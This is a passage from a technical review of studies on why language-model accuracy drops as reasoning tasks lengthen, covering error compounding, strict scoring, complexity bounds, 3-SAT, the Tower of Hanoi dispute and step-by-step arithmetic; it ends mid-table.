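Suppose each step in a chain of reasoning adds an error ε and multiplies the error carried over from earlier steps by g. If g is 0.5, the total stays below 2ε however long the chain gets. If g is 1.5, it reaches 113ε after ten steps. Li and colleagues trained language models with one to two billion parameters on graph algorithms, such as finding a shortest path, and found that errors grew faster than the number of steps. In a small transformer trained on a simpler numerical task, g stayed below one and longer chains gave more accurate results. Training that reduced the amplification raised accuracy by 3.5% on average and by 8.2% on longer inputs, which supports the idea that amplification contributes to the fall in accuracy, at least in small models. Their exact formula is a worst-case bound, and it overstated the measured gap about eightfold for one model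 and by a factor of 100,000 or more for two others.

A further objection is that models can notice a mistake and correct it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out how much this helps. In their model, a check accepts or rejects each step before the next one begins. After a rejection the model tries the step again, up to R times, and keeps the first version that passes. If the check rejects at most a share ρ of attempts, and at most a share α of the steps it accepts are wrong, then:

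P(correct) ≥ [(1 − ρ^R) × (1 − α)]^N

Liu and colleagues give an example of a 100-step task in which the model can try each step up to 12 times and a check rejects half of all attempts. Two in every 10,000 accepted steps are wrong. The chance of success is above 95%, with fewer than 200 attempts on average. If the rejected attempts were all wrong, the same model would almost never complete the 100 steps without the check.

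N is still in the exponent, however. Checking replaces the model's error rate with the rate at which errors get past the check, and extra attempts don't lower that second rate. For a 90% chance of solving the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, no more than about one accepted move in 10,000 can be wrong, and each extra disc halves that allowance. Accuracy would therefore fall at a higher level of complexity, but just as steeply. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the model never repairs an error that has passed the check. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't test the formula, because they use a different procedure.

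### Scores that require every part to be right

The same arithmetic applies to the checks in an all-or-nothing score. Suppose a model's rule for SLR-Bench classifies 95% of trains correctly, and its result on one train has no bearing on its result on another. The rule then passes an item with two trains 90% of the time (0.95²) and an item with 32 trains 19% of the time (0.95³²). Here are the pass rates at some of the benchmark's sizes for three rules of different quality:

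| Trains in the item | 90% of trains right | 95% of trains right | 99% of trains right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 90 | 98 |
| 6 | 53 | 74 | 94 |
| 12 | 28 | 54 | 89 |
| 22 | 10 | 32 | 80 |
| 32 | 3 | 19 | 72 |

Accuracy falls in each column even though the rule's quality stays the same. The fall is much smaller for very good rules, so stricter scoring affects weak models more than strong ones.

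In practice, results on different trains are not independent. A fully correct rule gets every train right, and a wrong rule tends to fail on trains with similar features. Naik and colleagues' search program got an average of 95% of trains right on the items with the longest rules. If the results were independent, it would have solved 19% to 32% of items with 22 to 32 trains, but it solved 44%. It did better because many of its rules were perfect and the rest got about 91% of trains right.

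Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, give exact limits on accuracy for the two-part case. They asked models whether logical formulas had a solution, and paired each formula that had none with a nearly identical one that did. A model got credit only if it answered both correctly. If r₁ is its accuracy on formulas with a solution and r₂ its accuracy on those without, the share of pairs it gets right is r₁ × r₂ plus the covariance, which measures how far its successes on the two coincide. This share cannot be higher than the smaller of r₁ and r₂, or lower than r₁ + r₂ − 1. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the individual formulas right but none of the pairs. Stricter scoring exposes this kind of guessing, so some of the drops it causes are not artefacts.

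If strict scoring were the main cause of falling accuracy, models would keep getting the same share of parts right as their share of correct complete answers fell. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for twelve models on 115 tasks about simple abstract machines. Overall, OpenAI's o3 got 56% of the parts right but only 28% of the complete answers. From the least to the most demanding type of machine, its score on parts fell by about a fifth, from 62% to 49%, and its score on complete answers fell by about a third, from 33% to 22%. Strict scoring therefore made an existing decline steeper.

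### What a network can compute in one pass

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, processes text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens in parallel, but it can use only what earlier layers have computed. The model therefore gets a fixed number of rounds of computation before it must produce the next token, however many sequential steps the problem requires.

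Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, summarise what theorists have proved about this limit. One pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit of simple logic and counting gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, TC⁰ excludes many fairly easy problems, including the general case of working out what follows from a list of simple if–then rules.

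Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can build on its earlier results. To find the fortieth person in a chain of relations, for example, it can look up one relation at a time and write down each name. According to the theory that Hazra and colleagues cite, a transformer that writes T steps can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial of the input length, such as its square or cube, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

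This account explains why base models fail earlier than reasoning models, but it doesn't predict the level at which either will fail. The proofs concern inputs of unlimited length, and a large network may handle quite long chains in a single pass. The proofs also assume that every written step is correct, whereas in practice errors can compound across steps.

The clearest prediction of this account is that more written working should help most on problems that need many steps in sequence. If accuracy kept falling at the same level of complexity however much the model wrote, that would be evidence against it. Hazra and colleagues' comparison supports the prediction. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was nearly perfect on two types of logic problem that need many steps but little search, while DeepSeek V3, the model it was built from, did worse. As expected, R1 also wrote more as the problems got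 longer, and the models without reasoning training wrote about the same amount each time.

### A limit on information

Another proposed limit concerns how much information a model can put into its output. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound…* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that require several lookups, or hops, in a text. In the paper, a "single pass" means one call to the model, including any reasoning it writes, rather than one pass through the network's layers.

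Their argument starts with the demand β, the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the question and the text, measured in bits. The output has a capacity C, also in bits, and cannot remove more uncertainty than that. If β is larger than C, some uncertainty is left over, and a theorem by the information theorist Robert Fano says that leftover uncertainty forces a minimum rate of errors. When all possible answers are about equally likely, the result simplifies to:

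Accuracy ≤ (C + 1) / β, or 100% if that is smaller

Wan and colleagues call the point where the demand β passes C + 1 the "accuracy cliff", though accuracy falls fairly gently as β rises past it. With a capacity C of 200 bits, a demand 10% above the threshold still allows 91% accuracy, and a demand twice the threshold allows 50%. Accuracy falls steeply with the number of hops because a second formula sets the demand at β₀ + αLγ^(h−1) for a text of length L and a question with h hops. If γ is 2, each additional hop nearly doubles the demand, and accuracy past the threshold falls by about half per hop. Wan and colleagues assume this growth and do not derive it.

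The larger problem is that the demand in the theorem is rarely that high. In a well-made benchmark the text determines the answer, so no uncertainty remains after reading it, β is zero and the bound allows perfect accuracy. The theorem doesn't measure the difficulty of working the answer out. Even if the text gave no information about the answer, choosing among a thousand names would take only about ten bits. A demand of 200 bits would require about 2²⁰⁰ equally likely answers.

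Wan and colleagues report that two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, followed the predicted curves on questions with one to four hops. This is weak support, because the theory doesn't fix the values of β₀, α and γ, so it could fit many declining curves. A better test would vary the number of hops and the number of possible answers separately, since the simplified bound depends only on the number of possible answers. The Personal Relation Task comes close to this, because it always has six people to choose from (2.6 bits). Accuracy still fell as the phrases got longer.

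### The 3-SAT threshold

Some problems are hard for every known method, and accuracy might fall because harder levels contain more of them. The standard example is 3-SAT. Hazra and colleagues present it as a menu puzzle in which each guest has three wishes and is satisfied if at least one is met. Ada is satisfied if the group orders pie, doesn't order a burger, or doesn't order ravioli. The solver has to choose dishes that satisfy everyone or report that this is impossible. Each dish is a variable, and each guest's set of wishes is a clause.

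The ratio of clauses to variables matters most. A random assignment of true and false values fails a random three-literal clause one time in eight, when all three literals are false. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, so the average number that satisfy all m clauses is 2^n × (7/8)^m. This average drops below one when there are more than 5.19 clauses per variable, and above that ratio random formulas almost never have a solution. The switch from solvable to unsolvable happens at a lower ratio, because a few formulas with very many solutions pull the average up.

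Methods from statistical physics put the switch from solvable to unsolvable random 3-SAT formulas at about 4.267 clauses per variable. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, proved that random formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable almost certainly have no solution once they are large enough. He cites a proved lower limit of 3.52. It is still not known whether the switch settles at one fixed ratio as formulas grow, but it is known to become sharper, with the probability of a solution falling from near one to near zero over a range of ratios that shrinks towards zero width.

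Formulas near the switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable are the hardest for conventional solvers. When a formula has few clauses, most choices lead to a solution, and when it has many, choices soon lead to a contradiction and the solver can stop. In between, solutions are rare or absent and contradictions appear only after many choices. When Zhang, Chen and Chen ran a solver on formulas with 75 variables, it made the most choices near 4.26 clauses per variable.

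Hazra and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on formulas with up to ten variables and ratios from 1 to 11. When the models had to find a solution or say that there was none, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% around the switch. R1 also did worse there, but it was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy ones.

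Length alone doesn't explain the dip in accuracy, because it recovered as the formulas got longer still. But the dip doesn't show that the models were searching for solutions. A model could do well at low ratios by proposing almost any menu, since most would work, and at high ratios by assuming that a long list of guests has no solution. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models do use prompt length this way. They also found that, apart from R1, the models did better on formulas with more solutions, as we would expect if they were guessing.

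R1's written reasoning looked more like a real search. It tried a value for one variable, followed the consequences, and went back when it reached a contradiction. When it failed, it had often stopped before covering all the possibilities, or lost track of details. In one case it considered 47 of 48 clauses, and in another it treated a variable as settled after abandoning the choice that settled it. Ten variables allow only 1,024 combinations, so these failures have little to do with the theoretical hardness of 3-SAT. They are closer to the errors in the compounding account, spread over a longer search.

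The pattern disappeared on larger formulas. Zhang, Chen and Chen tested twelve models on formulas with 75 variables at five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models classified nearly every formula as having a solution, so they were right almost every time at 3.5 and wrong almost every time from 5.0 upwards, with no recovery. GPT-5 and o1 kept much more of their accuracy at the high ratios, but neither showed the solver's sharp change near 4.26.

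The paired formulas gave a better measure of how size affects accuracy. GPT-5 got both members right in 79% of pairs with 25 variables and in 35% of pairs with 50, but the second figure is unreliable because only about a fifth of the 50-variable runs finished before a time limit. GPT-5 still did well at 50 variables on 2-SAT, a version with two literals per clause that has a fast general method. The difference between 2-SAT and 3-SAT suggests that the amount of search matters, although 3-SAT formulas also have longer clauses and, in these tests, probably more of them.

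If hardness is the cause, accuracy must fall as solver work rises among formulas of equal length. The best evidence would be a dip in accuracy that stays near a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.27 at every formula size, and that appears on both sides of the switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas once guessing can't help. Neither study tests this directly, because Hazra and colleagues' formulas are too small and most of Zhang, Chen and Chen's models were guessing.

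### Formal complexity classes

Computer scientists also rank types of problem by the resources they require. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks sets of strings, called languages, by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. A regular language needs only a fixed amount of memory. A context-free language, such as correctly matched brackets, needs a stack, which is a list that can be changed only at the top. A context-free language is deterministic if a machine with a stack can recognise it without ever guessing its next move. A context-sensitive language, such as strings with a run of a's followed by equal runs of b's and c's, needs memory in proportion to the length of the input. The top class, the recursively enumerable languages, may need unlimited memory.

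Dong and colleagues conclude that accuracy is "strictly stratified" by the hierarchy, with a sharp drop between context-free and context-sensitive languages. Their results are less orderly. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of their models got completely right, and the average for all twelve:

| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Other context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
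|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33 | 21 | 29 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 7 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 21 | 24 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42 | 21 | 19 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Average of 12 | 22 | 13 | 16 | 10 | 11 |

The average score shows a weak trend, highest for regular languages and lower for the top two classes. But GPT-5 scored three times as high on the top class as on the second-lowest, and of these five models only Sonnet 4 drops clearly between context-free and context-sensitive tasks. Each class has at most 29 tasks, so a single task changes a score by several points.

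Allowing repeated attempts moved the results further from the expected order of difficulty. When DeepSeek V3.1 had 32 tries at each task and needed only one correct try, it solved 65% of the tasks on non-deterministic context-free languages and 30% of those in the top class, but only 14% of the regular ones. If memory requirements limited accuracy, regular tasks should have been the easiest.

The kind of question may matter more than the class. Most tasks require a model to follow a machine step by step and report details such as the number of steps and the final state. Ordinary programs solve every task in under a millisecond, so none is hard in itself. When Dong and colleagues had a language model grade a sample of failed answers, it gave most models high marks for understanding the machine's description and lower marks for applying its rules. They also found that accuracy fell sharply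 as the input got longer. They say it fell more between classes than with length inside a class, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's uneven scores.

In *Assessing the (In)Ability of LLMs to Reason in Interval Temporal Logic*, Bellodi, Casavecchia and colleagues tested a much wider range of complexity classes and found no effect on accuracy. They used a logic for events that take up time, with operators for relations such as "during" and "later than". In this logic, if a second interval begins when the present one ends, and p holds in a third that begins when the second ends, then p holds later. Depending on which operators a formula may use, deciding whether it is always true ranges from as hard as 3-SAT to impossible for any general method.

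The main test had 2,000 formulas, half always true and half never true, so guessing would score 50%. Five open models from 2025 averaged between 57% and 71% across nine types of prompt. Most were heavily biased towards answering "invalid". With one prompt, DeepSeek V3 identified every false formula but only 4% of the true ones. Accuracy tended to fall as formulas got longer or had more deeply nested operators, though unevenly, and some models did worst on formulas of medium difficulty.

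Bellodi and colleagues then gave the best model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 100 short formulas from each of five complexity classes. Its accuracy was nearly the same on all five, including the class that no general method can decide.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a complexity class describes how the difficulty of the hardest problems of a type grows with their length, not how hard any particular short problem is. For example, "p or not p" is trivially true in every class. Bellodi and colleagues also made their formulas by starting from known laws and applying simple rules, such as replacing p with a longer expression, so a formula that took only a few steps has a short proof whatever its class. A fair test would need longer formulas from each class, including some whose shortest proofs are very long.

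## Tower of Hanoi and other long procedures

In a long procedure, the solver knows the method, or has it in the prompt, and must carry it out without a mistake. The usual example is the Tower of Hanoi. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy on it fell to zero at about eight or nine discs, which set off a public argument about whether such models can reason. Critics replied that the tests were at fault. Later experiments confirmed that models of that period failed Hanoi at about that size, but overturned part of the result on a second puzzle. They also suggest that the models mostly knew the method but made mistakes applying it.

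### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles whose size they could raise one unit at a time:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them, and have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
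- River Crossing: actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The shortest Checker Jumping solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves for n checkers of each colour, so it grows much more slowly than Hanoi's. In River Crossing and Blocks World, the shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to the number of people or blocks. A program checked each answer move by move and failed it at the first illegal move. Any legal solution counted, even if it was not the shortest.

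Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, its base model. They also tested o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model distilled from R1. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had about 25 attempts at each size. Each number of discs has only one Hanoi puzzle, so all of a model's attempts at a given size were at the same problem.

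On the smallest puzzles, the base models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote much less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. The reasoning models failed at very different solution lengths: around eight discs in Hanoi (255 moves), four checkers of each colour in Checker Jumping (24 moves) and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves).

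The number of thinking tokens rose with puzzle size, then fell at about the size where accuracy reached zero. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smallest for Claude, and most runs ended well short of the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues also extracted every candidate solution from Claude's written reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and then proposed wrong ones. On Hanoi puzzles with five to seven discs, its candidates improved slightly as its reasoning went on, and with eight or more discs almost none were right.

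### When the prompt contains the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues then included pseudocode for the standard recursive solution in the Hanoi prompt. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs. This surprised them, because following a method should take much less work than finding one. The simplest explanation is that the models already knew the method, so the pseudocode gave them nothing new.

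To answer that objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no gain. But their pseudocode for Checker Jumping describes a trial-and-error search that tries each legal move and backs up from dead ends, without listing the moves or giving a rule for choosing them. A model that followed it would still have to do the whole search, so this test is weak evidence about whether models can carry out prescribed steps.

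The length of the solution also doesn't explain where the first mistake occurred. Claude solved the five-disc Hanoi (31 moves) almost every time, and with ten discs it made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, it made its first mistake after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

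The two puzzles also differ in how much search each move requires. In the shortest Hanoi solution, the smallest disc moves on every odd-numbered turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on every even-numbered turn only one legal move is available for the other discs. A solver who knows this never has to search. In River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, only nine of the 21 possible first boatloads are safe, and a safe one may still make no progress toward a solution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) accordingly treats the number of available moves and the solution length as separate limits on what such models can learn.

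### Output limits and the 15-disc program

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short paper that Alex Lawsen wrote largely with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire", but adds that some of the problems it raised were real. Marcus emphasized the admission in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, a post defending the Apple results. The arguments still need to be checked individually, because other critics made some of them too.

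Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that models ran out of room to write their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves space for 12 discs but not 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the sizes above 12. But the models they tested were already failing at eight discs, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepted that a hard limit couldn't explain this and argued that models choose to stop early. The evidence was a model's output, posted on Twitter, that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

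Early stopping cannot explain illegal moves, because a model that only stopped early would leave an unfinished list of correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 with ten discs, and at around move 40 or 50 with eight.

Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens, while the programs took fewer than 5,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct program, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. The Hanoi program is a textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory, and Shojaee and colleagues compare such tests to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. But the result shows that the models knew the method, which would also explain why the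 pseudocode didn't help them.

Lawrence Chan, who reproduced some of the Apple results for the post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, questions judging models without their tools, since even ordinary chatbots can run code. This is a fair objection to broad conclusions about AI systems, but it doesn't explain why a model without tools loses accuracy as the puzzle grows.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) ran a better test of the length explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten discs, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs up, so the length of a single answer was not the main obstacle.

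Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the model also has a cognitive limit, because one wrong move in the 255 still ruined the run, however short each request was. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) removes this weakness by having models vote on every move. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns, the results were worse and problems began at four discs. The pair usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, and kept using many tokens on puzzles they couldn't solve.

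### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's strongest objection concerned River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The original experiments included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from the revised paper. They write only that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, and argue that their conclusion stands because models already fail with three pairs, a solvable case.

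Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' results weaken that defence. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, with two to 100 pairs and boats for two, three or four people. It had little trouble with the puzzles that used a boat for two, including the largest, which has three pairs, the size at which the Apple team's models collapsed. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

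The 100-pair puzzle is long but simple. Two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and the solver can repeat this until everyone is over. This takes 197 crossings, and no actor leaves their own agent. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few valid solutions and no simple sequence to repeat. A boat for three can take at most five pairs across. Difficulty therefore peaks at an intermediate size, and a list of about 200 moves can be easier than a much shorter one.

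### Comparison with a constant error rate

R1's Hanoi results allow a test of the compounding formula. It solved the eight-disc puzzle 18.2% of the time, which implies about one wrong move in 150. At that constant rate, the predictions are:

| Discs | Moves | Predicted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81 |
| 6 | 63 | 66 |
| 7 | 127 | 43 |
| 8 | 255 | 18 (measured) |
| 9 | 511 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1 |

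R1 collapsed at nine discs. With a true success rate of 3%, about 25 attempts would all fail a little under half the time, so the collapse is consistent with the prediction. At seven discs, accuracy seems to have been somewhat higher than predicted, because Shojaee and colleagues report that models solved more than half of the puzzles that needed roughly 100 moves. The measured fall may therefore be steeper than a constant error rate would produce. But the 18.2% success rate probably comes from only four successes in 22 usable attempts, so the error rate calculated from it is only a rough estimate.

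The timing of the first mistakes fits a constant error rate less well. At one error in 150 moves, half of the failed ten-disc attempts should go wrong within the first 104 moves, close to the reported figure of around 100. Half of the failed eight-disc attempts should go wrong by move 79, but the reported figure is 40 or 50. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, earlier than with ten. If these differences are more than noise, the chance of an error per move depends on the size of the puzzle, and compounding isn't the whole explanation.

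Shojaee and colleagues reject the compounding explanation because R1 also collapsed at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most probable next token. This setting removes randomness but not mistakes, since the most probable token can be wrong. It also makes a collapse look more abrupt, because with one puzzle per size and no randomness, every attempt should give the same result, so accuracy can only be near 0% or near 100%.

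*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) favours accumulated errors as the explanation. Models had to write the first c moves of a ten-disc puzzle, so the number of moves could rise gradually instead of doubling with each added disc. The discs' labels were shuffled so that models couldn't repeat a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed for large c, as in the Apple experiments, and the accuracy curve fitted a model in which small random errors add up.

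*LEAD* (2026) separates o4-mini's errors into choosing a wrong move and carrying out a move incorrectly. Wrong choices were the main problem in Hanoi. Execution errors were more common in Checker Jumping, perhaps because transformers are poor at copying long runs of identical symbols, such as a row of red checkers. Each Hanoi disc has its own number, which makes the position easier to update. The way a puzzle is written can therefore affect the error rate without changing the puzzle's logic.

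In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made the first 22 moves of a seven-disc puzzle correctly. On move 23, it tried to move disc 5 from the first peg, although it had already moved that disc to the third peg on move 16. It continued with invalid moves, stopped at move 63 of 127 and wrote that every disc had reached its destination. The solution for six discs takes exactly 63 moves, so the model may have confused the two puzzles.

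### Nine puzzles with strict checks

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to nine puzzles and some newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. A program checked every answer and gave it one of three labels: pass, fail (a readable but wrong answer) or collapse (no complete, readable answer within the token budget). Results on five of the puzzles show how much the thresholds vary:

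| Puzzle | Levels all six models solved | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 1–2 | Four of the six models collapsed at level 4, but not Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Water Jug (measuring an exact volume) | 1–3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and none solved level 5 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 1–2 | GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to 6, while most others failed from level 3 |
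| Rubik's Cube | 1–3 | Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | None | GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved level 1, and no model got further |

GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all tests, more than any other model, yet it failed on a Hanoi level that DeepSeek V3.2 handled. The ranking of the models changes with the puzzle, which is hard to explain if models fail because a single general capacity for reasoning runs out.

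Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following a real algorithm should lose accuracy gradually, so a sudden collapse points to shallow pattern matching. But their own formula for Hanoi, the compounding formula, predicts a steep fall even for a model that follows the algorithm throughout and slips at a constant rate. They also define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest. Every declining curve has such a point, so finding one isn't evidence of a sudden change.

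The token budget also complicates the results. Utsho and colleagues set it high enough for the lower levels and kept it the same for the higher ones to see whether models would reduce their effort. They found that longer reasoning often still ended in a wrong answer. But collapses include both responses that used up the budget and responses that were garbled, so we can't tell from the figures how often running out of tokens was the cause.

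Two of the checks also deserve caution. The Checker Jumping program tests only that a checker jumps over an occupied square. Because the only empty square in the row is the one the checker lands on, every forward jump into it passes, including an illegal jump over a checker of the same colour. In Sudoku, GPT-5 Pro failed above the lowest level, but GPT-5 solved all five of the "human normal" Sudokus in Berdoz and colleagues' tests, so the failure may have more to do with the format, an unbroken string of 81 digits, than with logic.

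### Arithmetic with every step supplied

Arithmetic removes the need to find a method. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models two numbers and a numbered list of simple operations, and asked for the final value. For example, with inputs 6 and 2, a five-step procedure could run as follows:

1. Add the inputs: 6 + 2 = 8.
2. Subtract the second input from the result of step 1: 8 − 2 = 6.
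3. Divide the result of step 2 by the second input: 6 / 2 = 3.
4. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 1: 3 × 8 = 24.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 4: 24 − 6 = 18.

Panda and colleagues created 55,000 such problems with 5 to 95 steps and tested 15 open models, from 1.5 billion parameters to about a trillion. Average accuracy fell from 63% at five steps to 20% at 95. It also fell by about 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps earlier, instead of only the previous one. These procedures did not have more steps, but the models had to keep track of more intermediate results.

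Larger numbers explain part of the decline, but accuracy still fell from 60% to 34% when every value stayed below 100. Strict marking also lowers scores. When Panda and colleagues checked each written step to within 0.1%, Mistral's Magistral model completed an average of 52% of the steps before its first error. With a tolerance of 1%, it completed 85%, so many of its mistakes were small approximations.

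A constant error rate per step fits the final answers poorly. A rate that gives 63% accuracy at five steps would give well under 1% at 95, but the observed accuracy was 20%. Averaging over strong and weak models slows the apparent fall, and some wrong answers had nothing to do with the number of steps. A constant rate fits the written steps much better. For the ten models that usually showed their working, the average share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% at five steps to 28% at 95. An error rate of 3.9% per step reproduces the 89% and predicts 25% at 95 steps.

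Despite that close match, the mix of mistakes changed. Arithmetic slips remained the most common first error, but the share caused by using the wrong numbers or skipping steps rose from 22.5% to 36.3%. Seven of the ten models also gave the right final answer on 12% to 20% of the problems despite an incorrect step, which can happen when later steps don't use the faulty result.

Some models wrote less than the task required. At 95 steps, 43% of the wrong answers were missing or unreadable, compared with 29% at five steps. As procedures got longer, more models also wrote fewer steps than the prompt listed, and gpt-oss-120b often gave an answer without showing any steps. The length limit probably didn't cause this, because Panda and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and reran any attempt that reached this limit without an answer, using the longest context the model supported.

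### What long procedures measure

Panda and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence that long procedures test bookkeeping, since their models didn't have to find a method and still lost most of their accuracy. Hanoi with more than seven or eight discs also mainly tests bookkeeping. The models could write a correct program for 15 discs, so they didn't lack the method, though *LEAD*'s analysis suggests they can still have trouble working out which move comes next. River Crossing tests search when there are four or five pairs and the boat holds three, because the solver has to find one of a few valid sequences.

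Shojaee and colleagues reply that carrying out steps reliably is part of reasoning, and ask how a model that can't do so could write complex code. But a person can understand a 255-line calculation and still make a slip in it, and several of the models in this dispute could write a program whose output they couldn't list. A low score on a long procedure is good evidence that a model will make mistakes when it works unaided for a long time, but weak evidence that it can't reason about a short, unfamiliar problem.

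A model's willingness to write out every step is the hardest factor to measure. Models abbreviate, skip steps and reduce their thinking on large puzzles, but none of these experiments measures how many failures this causes. A clear answer would require separate counts of illegal moves, lists that stop early and responses that reach the output limit. The tests also cover models only up to about GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it is unknown at how many discs or steps today's strongest models begin to fail.

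## The same rule with larger inputs and different wording

A model that fails a long logic problem may have reasoned badly or misread the text. Graded benchmarks seldom separate these two causes, but a few experiments keep the logical rule the same and change only the length of the text, the wording or the subject matter.

### Queues of up to 1,024 people

Jiang and Zhai's queue test, from October 2026, relies on the rule that if A is in front of B and B is in front of C, then A is in front of C. Each question gives one sentence for every pair of neighbours in a queue, in shuffled order, and asks about the two people at the ends. Half the correct answers are "yes". Every question comes in two equivalent wordings, which for four people could be:

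- Original: Bob is in front of Cara. Amy is in front of Bob. Cara is in front of Dan. Is Amy in front of Dan?
- Reworded: Dan is behind Cara. Amy is in front of Bob. Cara is behind Bob. Is Amy in front of Dan?

The correct answer to both questions is "yes". Invariance is the share of pairs on which a model gives the same answer twice, whether or not that answer is correct, so answering "no" to both also counts. A model that always says "yes" has 100% invariance but is right only half the time.

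GPT-4.1, a base model from 2025, had these results on 200 pairs at each size:

| People in the queue | Both right (%) | One right (%) | Both wrong (%) | Mean accuracy (%) | Invariance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 |
| 1,024 | 56.8 | 32.7 | 10.5 | 73.1 | 67.3 |

With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original questions right and 68.5% of the reworded ones. It got both right 56.8% of the time, not far above the 53% expected if its successes on the two were independent. At this size, a right answer to one wording does little to predict whether the model will get the other right.

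Some of the disagreement is random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-4.1 identical prompts twice, its answers matched 96.4% of the time across all sizes, compared with 87.9% when the wording differed. The gap was between 6 and 11 percentage points for all six models in the main test. For weak models, though, most of the disagreement is random. GPT-5 Mini's answers matched on 75.1% of identical prompts and 67.1% of reworded ones.

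The size at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the model. GPT-5 ran here at its lowest effort setting, and Qwen3.5-27B ran with its long reasoning switched off:

| People | GPT-4.1, original / reworded (%) | GPT-5, original / reworded (%) | Qwen3.5-27B, original / reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
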